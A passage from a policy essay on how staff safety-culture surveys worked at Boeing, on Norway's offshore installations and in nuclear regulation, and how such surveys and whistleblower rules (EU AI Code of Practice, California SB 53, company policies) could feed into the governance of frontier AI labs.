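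The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how investigators planned their own survey of Boeing's staff. They had a questionnaire ready to send out on 1 October 2024, but the machinists' union went on strike about two weeks earlier. The investigators postponed the survey, and the strike lasted seven weeks. In December they cancelled the survey because they thought the answers would no longer describe the factory as it had been in September 2023, when workers were building the aircraft.

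That left the investigators with a few interviews. Several production workers said they felt comfortable taking concerns to their managers, while others feared reprisals or being seen as troublemakers. The NTSB concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture and asked the FAA to convene another independent panel. If an outside body had been surveying the factory every year, the investigators would have had survey answers from 2023.

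The interviews also showed that most of the workers associated "safety culture" with health and safety standards at work, so a survey that used the phrase might have drawn more answers about hard hats than about missing bolts. "Safety" could be just as ambiguous at an AI lab, where one person may think of weapons risk and another of offensive chatbot replies.

Boeing has since run its own surveys. In early 2025, 67% of staff were proud to work there, and 42% had confidence in senior leaders' ability to make decisions, communicate direction and respond to concerns, according to Airways. Staff also said it was hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. They wanted more contact with higher-level leaders, FlightGlobal reports. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg presented the results at staff meetings, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback*.

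Nine months later, pride had risen to 79% and staff answered every repeated question more positively, according to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026). Staff still wanted leaders to be more visible, to listen and to act. The announcement gives no figures for confidence in senior leaders or fear of retaliation, which would be the most useful to outsiders.

People can also overlook a bad survey result because it has improved. When Boeing reported better survey results in 2022, Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, pointed out in The Spokesman-Review that a quarter of people still feared retaliation.

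Reports to Speak Up and similar channels nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* attributes the increase to growing trust. Edmondson's hospital study makes this explanation plausible, but staff may also have seen more faults or become more alert after the accident. The share of staff who received an answer to their reports would be more informative, especially since the expert panel had found that many did not get one.

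In July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing the final safety certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It based the decision on production quality. Boeing and the agency had issued certificates in alternating weeks since September 2025. According to the FAA (2026), inspectors had found comparable quality for eight months, whoever issued the certificates. The agency said it would continue to assess Boeing's safety culture, but it did not cite any measure of culture as a reason for the decision.

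Alternating weeks allow a better comparison than most culture research can, because the factory and its workers were the same in both. But they test only whether Boeing is as strict as the FAA at the end of the production line, and a mechanic's concern could still fail to reach an executive. In November 2026 the US transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA itself oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

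### Norway's offshore workers

Norway has the longest record of these cases. Its offshore safety regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), has surveyed offshore petroleum workers every two years since 2001. The survey is part of a wider project that began in 1999, when employers, unions and officials were unsure how major changes in the industry were affecting safety. Havtil (2026) reports on the thirteenth round, held in autumn 2025.

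The consultancy Safetec runs the survey for the regulator, Havtil. Participation is voluntary and answers are anonymised. Havtil says it publishes the overall results and that each facility or contractor with enough replies receives its own report. The project's stated aims include measuring the effect of safety work and finding the areas that most need attention, but not grading companies.

The questionnaire has 39 statements about health and safety at the respondent's workplace. One is about feeling pressure not to report injuries or other incidents that might "mess up the statistics". Answers to it improved between 2023 and 2025, as did answers about peer pressure affecting safety judgments. Workers became less positive about whether colleagues always plan risky operations carefully.

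In 2025, 6,349 people replied, which Havtil estimates from hours worked to be 25.7% of the workforce. That is low, but Havtil argues that the mix of respondents matters more than their number and has stayed broadly stable. However, the share of respondents aged 41 to 50 fell from 30% in 2011 to 18.6% in 2025. Contractors' staff are somewhat underrepresented, even though they provide about two-thirds of the replies.

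Havtil interprets the survey alongside records of leaks, near misses, injuries and tests of safety equipment. These sources can disagree, as they did in the 2025 results on maintenance. Workers had become less inclined to say that poor maintenance was making their workplace less safe, but companies' figures showed that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations had nearly doubled in a year. The hours spent on maintenance had also risen, so workers may have noticed the extra work but not the growing backlog. A regulator with only the survey would have concluded that maintenance was improving.

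The disagreement went the other way in 2017, when the questionnaire results were poor even though the risk of major accidents was falling. Havtil's *RNNP* describes how the regulator followed up with interviews offshore to ask workers what was behind the results. More employees had become worried that recent changes in the industry were having unintended effects on risk and the working environment.

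It's hard to say whether any of this has made the work safer. There were 32 near misses with the potential for a major accident in 2025, the same as in 2024, and the number has been lower since 2013 than before. But there is no comparable group of Norwegian installations without the survey, and better equipment or stricter rules could also explain the drop.

### Nuclear power and the regulators themselves

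The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out the traits of a good safety culture in a 2011 policy statement. The International Atomic Energy Agency later published a list that the National Academies describe as a modest rewording of it. According to that list, staff should feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination, and each site should evaluate whether its policies allow this. A survey is one way to do so, but the list doesn't set a score that sites must reach.

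The commission also surveys its own staff, and at least 70% of them reply. At the FAA's aviation safety office, only 30% of staff answered the 2022 survey and 37% answered the next one, although officials had made it much easier. Each person received 20 questions from a pool of more than 80 and took less than eight minutes on average, and a neutral third party collected the answers. Evidently, a short, anonymous survey isn't enough to get most people to reply. Perhaps the commission's staff reply more often because they have seen their answers lead to more changes, but we can't tell that from the response rates alone.

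FAA officials said that the staff who did answer the survey felt free to speak up without retribution, but that leaders needed to better explain the reasons for their decisions. In terms of the five stages of a warning, staff could voice concerns but did not always get a reasoned answer.

Regulators have good reason to examine their own culture. International investigators concluded that the culture of Japan's nuclear regulator contributed to the Fukushima disaster. A later review, cited by the National Academies, lists the regulator's failure to act decisively on credible warnings among the causes. If an engineer at an AI lab gives up on her managers and writes to a regulator, the regulator can also fail to act on her warning.

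The National Academies are sceptical of survey scores in general. They quote an earlier report of theirs that calls survey metrics "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". They see surveys mainly as a way to start conversations between leaders and staff, which is hard to reconcile with rewarding a company for a high score.

### Three ways to use a survey officially

The table compares who ran each survey or review and what came of it.

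| Case | Who ran it | Who saw the results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA survey of Boeing engineers | The regulator | The regulator; the press reported the main figure | A new review of the company |
| Expert panel on Boeing | Outside experts, using company and union surveys | The panel; the public saw findings without scores | 53 recommendations and an action plan |
| Boeing's staff surveys in 2025 | The company | The company; the public saw selected figures | More leadership training, and a change that each team's leader must pursue |
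| Norway's offshore survey | A consultancy, for the regulator | The public saw overall results; facilities saw their own | Interviews after the 2017 survey |
| FAA survey of its own safety staff | A neutral third party | FAA officials, who briefed the National Academies | Follow-up plans, which senior managers were still reviewing in March 2024 |

An official body can give credit for running a survey, give credit for a high score, or use the results only to decide where to look.

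**Credit for running a survey** is the mildest option. Some hospital rating and accreditation schemes work this way, and the expert panel's call for regular surveys at Boeing has a similar aim. A company that gets the same credit for a score of 50% as for 90% has little reason to inflate its score, but also little reason to learn from the survey.

Boeing required all employees to take training on its safety management system in 2021, 2022 and 2023. It counted how many completed the training, but the expert panel noted that the company did not measure what they had learned. When NTSB investigators later interviewed production workers about the door accident, none could describe what a safety management system was. A scheme that gives companies credit for running surveys could similarly produce a completed questionnaire every year and nothing else. Requiring the company to publish its response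 rate and what it did about the results would help, as long as somebody checks what it publishes.

**Credit for a high score** gives managers a reason to improve the culture, but also a reason to raise the score by other means. If a scheme awards full credit when 70% of answers are favourable, a site with 200 respondents and a score of 67% needs only six more favourable answers. Adding a "don't know" option to the American hospital survey raised scores by about two points, so a similar change could close most of the three-point gap.

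None of the officials in the table tied money or a licence to a culture score, so these cases can't show how much scores would inflate if they did. Boeing's rising results in 2025 are ambiguous because its leaders badly needed good news but had also changed how they trained managers and responded to staff. The Norwegian item about pressure to protect the statistics suggests that people offshore sometimes feel pushed to make official numbers look better.

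A regulator could test for inflated scores by letting the company run the official survey, then asking a random sample of staff the same questions in a confidential survey that doesn't count towards the company's assessment. If 82% answer favourably in the first survey and 70% in the second, most of the 12-point difference is probably inflation, provided that similar people replied to both.

**Using scores to decide where to inspect** has the best support in these cases. The FAA did this after its survey of Boeing's engineers, and Havtil did something similar in 2017. The survey also doesn't have to be as accurate for this use, because a misleadingly low score leads to a few unnecessary interviews rather than the loss of a licence. Nor did the FAA need a benchmark, since a result of 35% would have justified a closer look whatever the figure was at Airbus.

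A regulator that inspects only teams with low survey scores won't find out which high scores are wrong. Managers who want to avoid inspection also have a reason to push scores up. The regulator could address both problems by choosing some of its visits at random. If the high-scoring teams it visits are losing as many warnings as the low-scoring ones, it should stop using the survey to choose which teams to inspect.

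### What AI labs lack

Norway's system depends on one regulator, Havtil, that every offshore company answers to. AI labs have no common regulator, and a lab can choose its own questions and publish only the results it likes. Havtil can also compare many installations that do similar work, while there are only about six frontier labs.

The Norwegian survey has run long enough for Havtil to recognise a temporary dip. Several of its measures of safety climate fell in 2021 and were back near their 2019 levels two years later. With only the 2019 and 2021 results, officials might have thought the decline was lasting. A new survey of AI labs would have the same difficulty, made worse by staff who join, leave and change teams much faster. If it started in 2027 and ran every two years, it would not reach its thirteenth round until 2051.

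Norway also has agreed measures of safety outcomes to compare with the survey answers. It counts only gas and oil leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second, and it adjusts incident figures for hours worked. AI labs have no shared definition of losing control of an agent. Most AI researchers also don't seem to have a union that could run a rival survey, as the two unions at Boeing did.

A review of a single company, like the one at Boeing, doesn't require a long data series or other companies for comparison, so it could be copied sooner, perhaps at one lab after a serious incident. But the reviewers need access. An act of Congress backed the Boeing panel, and Boeing can't sell an airliner without the FAA's approval. California has less leverage over OpenAI. The state says its subpoenas had produced no internal company messages by the time it sued.

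## How could culture measures enter the governance of AI labs?

The European Union can fine an AI lab or order it to reduce a model's risks, and its code of practice for advanced models mentions anonymous staff surveys. But none of the rules below requires a lab to run one. These rules mostly cover formal reports and protection from retaliation, so a lab could follow them all without knowing how many of its engineers' ordinary warnings reach a decision-maker.

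### The EU's seven examples

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign agree to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people who manage severe risks take a balanced approach to them (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online copy of the full text).

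The measure gives seven examples of such a culture. In one, anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. In another, staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports appropriately. Others include leaders explaining the framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, and no retaliation against people who take information to the authorities. The list ends in "and/or", so a company can satisfy the measure without running a survey.

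The engineer who found the frozen machines would have answered favourably on all three survey topics. She was comfortable telling her manager, she knew whom to tell, and she understood the 8% threshold. The example about reporting channels is closer to what happened to her warning, but a message to a manager probably wouldn't count as a report.

The wording also gives labs a reason not to survey their staff, because the example describes a favourable result. A lab that runs a survey and learns that its testers are afraid has created evidence against itself, while a lab that never asks lacks only one example out of seven. Signatories agree to keep track of their risk processes and key decisions for the EU's AI Office, and this commitment might cover a bad survey result. Giving labs credit for investigating what a survey finds would be a better incentive.

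The Code is much more precise about who is responsible for risk. Under Measure 8.1, a large company is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk, an executive who doesn't also run research or products monitors it, and someone gives the board assurance with help from internal auditors. Measure 8.3 has no equivalent test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets both measures but concentrates on 8.1 and provides a detailed checklist only for that one. Labs therefore have good guidance on who should receive a warning, but much less on how to show that the warning reached them.

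### Who has signed, and who checks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the risk-culture measure. Meta and the main Chinese labs are not on the list of signatories. They must still comply with the AI Act if they offer such models in the EU, but they can choose another way to show that they comply.

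The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that companies can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, but that only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says the office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with companies. A poor survey result would most likely lead to such a discussion, since the Code mentions surveys only as an example.

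The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the summer's incidents, it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Risk culture isn't among the reported topics. Legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

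### What the law gives a person who speaks up

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal process for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An employee who reports is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses.

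Once a warning enters this process, the law requires that people at the top receive it and that the person who raised it gets an answer. The engineer's warning failed at both of these stages. But she might not think that 12 successes out of 130 amount to a specific and substantial danger. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She would have a better case if the 8% limit were in the lab's published safety framework, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

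A quarterly briefing could also come two months too late, since her release was nine days away. The process covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She would qualify, but a product engineer who came across the same log might not.

SB 53 could make a culture survey enforceable without new legislation. A lab that put a yearly survey into its framework would have to carry it out and could not make a materially false statement about having done so (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The penalty can reach $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). This liability also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the survey out of the framework.

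The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Under the directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Office also has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI companies, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. The report quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

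New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, mainly covers published safety plans and incident reports rather than how staff raise concerns. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act when it was introduced in Congress in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Such a board could ask every lab the same survey questions, which no American body does now.

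### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) comes close to addressing whether warnings reach decision-makers. When someone escalates a safety concern, the company's compliance team reviews it with experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with sufficient information. The team may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

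Staff can use an anonymous line that lets the compliance team reply without learning who they are. The policy also bans subtle retaliation, such as a pattern of isolating someone. One lab insider told AIWI they feared something similar.

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns, and promises only that the compliance team will follow up and say when the review has ended. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The distinction makes some sense, because experts can honestly disagree about a model's risks in a way they can't about a forged invoice. But an engineer who raises a concern days before a release needs a deadline more than someone reporting last year's expenses.

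OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal channels first and expects managers to escalate them promptly. This is sensible, but it means most warnings will never enter the system that the compliance team tracks. The company could report that it handled every escalated concern perfectly even if managers had shortened dozens of others.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which reviewed an earlier version, raised the question of how much of it was public relations and pointed out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will. The new version has more detail, but most staff probably still depend on the company for their jobs and shares.

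Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers suspected failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A policy like this works best when somebody has clearly skipped a required step. The engineer's case is harder because everyone at her lab thought they were following the rules, and the error was in the count.

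xAI once listed an employee survey among the things it might publish, but the survey had nothing to do with warnings. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, the idea was to ask staff for their forecasts of AI progress, such as future benchmark results. The same document allowed employees to report anonymously if the company wasn't following its framework. Both passages are missing from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June and mentions only "employee escalation" as one way of learning about incidents.

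The newer version also drops safety culture as an example of what xAI might examine after an incident. The company can't be held to a written promise that it has removed, but the removal doesn't show that xAI has closed its anonymous channel, which SB 53 requires large developers to have anyway.

### Four places to send a bad result

Suppose an AI lab surveys its testers and finds that 30 of them raised a serious concern in the past year and that 12 of them never got an answer. The lab could give this result to its board, an outside auditor, a regulator or the public.

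**The board** can act fastest. It could delay the next release until someone has looked into the unanswered concerns. Before seeing the results, it should decide what would trigger an inquiry, such as more than a quarter of concerns going unanswered. Otherwise, directors may talk themselves into accepting 40%.

Executives are best placed to suppress the result on this route because they usually prepare the board's papers. They could write that "most testers who raised concerns received a response", which would be true but would obscure the survey's findings, just as the manager's summary obscured the engineer's warning. The firm that runs the survey should therefore send its tables straight to the committee that oversees risk. Because few people see the results and the press doesn't report them, staff have less reason to flatter their employer than on the other routes, provided they trust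 the survey firm. The drawback is that a board can fail to act on the result without anyone outside knowing.

**An outside auditor** would use the result to decide which records to read. Because the survey is anonymous, the auditor can't look up the 12 concerns, but can trace that team's findings and see where they stopped being passed on. If the records confirm the problem, the auditor can refuse to give the board a clean report.

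However, the lab chooses and pays the auditor, and can keep the testing team's records out of the contract. The Code defines an independent external party as one with no financial dependence on the company, and a firm that earned half its income from one lab would hardly qualify. Many labs would also have little internal auditing to build on. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of 12 companies' safety frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. Staff may be more candid with an outsider, unless company lawyers brief them first. Some interviewees at Boeing reported such briefings.

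A regulator could receive the survey results confidentially. Under SB 53, large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A lab could add to that summary how many testers replied to the survey, how many had raised concerns, and how many got an answer. If 12 of the 30 testers who raised concerns got no answer, the regulator would have good reason to ask for documents, but not to impose a fine.

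The lab writes the filing, so it could leave the numbers out. Lying about them would be riskier than omitting them, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The regulator could also file the summary without reading it.

Both systems offer some secrecy. California exempts the internal-use assessments and employees' reports from its public records law. The AI Office must handle what signatories send it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Employees could still become less candid, because they may worry that their comments will end up in a lawsuit, or more candid, because somebody with legal powers will read them.

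**Publication** gives the result to people who can't stop a release but can pressure those who can. A researcher might turn down a job offer, or a legislator might call a hearing. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

Publication makes it easiest for a company to hide a bad result, because it can publish a better one instead. For example, it could announce that 94% of all staff feel comfortable raising concerns and not mention the 12 testers. Publication is also likely to reduce candour the most, because respondents know that a low score could become a headline about their employer. In some cases the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but it doesn't require them to publish survey results.

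A lab could combine several routes. The board and the auditor could see the detailed scores, while the regulator receives only the few counts about unanswered concerns. The public could learn who ran the survey, how many people replied, and whether the board ordered an inquiry. That would tell outsiders less than a score, but it would be harder to inflate and would give staff less to fear. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a similar yearly summary of employees' formal reports, without names.

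### What companies object to

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company that the article doesn't name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. However, a California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, a bill with such protections. Two industry groups opposed the bill and three others wanted changes.

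AIWI replies that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, and that companies in other industries, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, publish theirs. This argument is even stronger for a survey percentage, which reveals nothing about how to train a model. Written comments are riskier to publish because a tester might describe an unreleased model's results on a weapons test, but the survey firm could share them only with the auditor and the board. SB 53 also lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

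Companies could also complain about the burden. A 15-minute survey of 5,000 people takes 1,250 working hours, which is less than one employee's working year. Following up takes more time, and much of that work falls on testers, who may already be short of time before a release. A lab could survey everyone once a year and interview only teams with poor results.

The legal burden may worry executives more. If a survey finds 12 unanswered concerns, an attorney general can subpoena it after an accident, and a company's lawyers may well advise against running one. Lawmakers could restrict the use of survey answers in court, but this would also deprive victims of evidence that the company knew about a problem. A narrower rule might protect individual answers while leaving the board's response open to scrutiny. Directors would then risk more by ignoring a bad result than by commissioning the survey.

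Comparing survey results between labs can often mislead. One lab may report 85% because it asked whether staff can talk to their manager, and another 60% because it asked whether executives reply. Even identical questions can mean different things to different workforces. Instead of being ranked against each other, labs should each compare their own teams and their own results over time. A regulator could still require a few common counts, such as how many concerns were raised and how many were answered, if it defined "concern" and "answered" for all labs.

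### Enough for an inquiry

A low survey score can be a good reason to investigate a team even if the survey is wrong fairly often. Suppose ten of a lab's 60 teams lose most of their warnings and the other 50 pass most of theirs on. The survey gives low scores to seven of the ten, but also to ten of the 50.

| | Loses most warnings | Passes most on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 7 | 10 | 17 |
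| Acceptable score | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| All teams | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Of the 17 low-scoring teams, seven (41%) lose most of their warnings, compared with 17% of all teams. An inspector who visits all 17 will find those seven serious problems, but the other ten teams will lose a few days to interviews. If the survey is this accurate, it is useful for choosing which teams to inspect.

Certification requires much more, because a release depends on many teams at once. Only 7% of the 43 teams with acceptable scores lose most of their warnings. But if a release depends on eight of those teams, chosen at random, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them is losing most of its warnings, even though the board would have a certificate for every team.

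These figures are invented, and nobody knows how accurate a survey would be at an AI lab. A more accurate survey would improve the odds, but it couldn't detect a danger that no one had noticed or show that executives responded sensibly to a warning they received. Wrongly certifying a lab could also do far more damage than an unnecessary inquiry.

A board could therefore delay a release over a low culture score while someone checks the records, but still require that check when the score is high. The engineer's lab would have to compare her test logs with the release documents even if her team had scored 6.5 out of 7.
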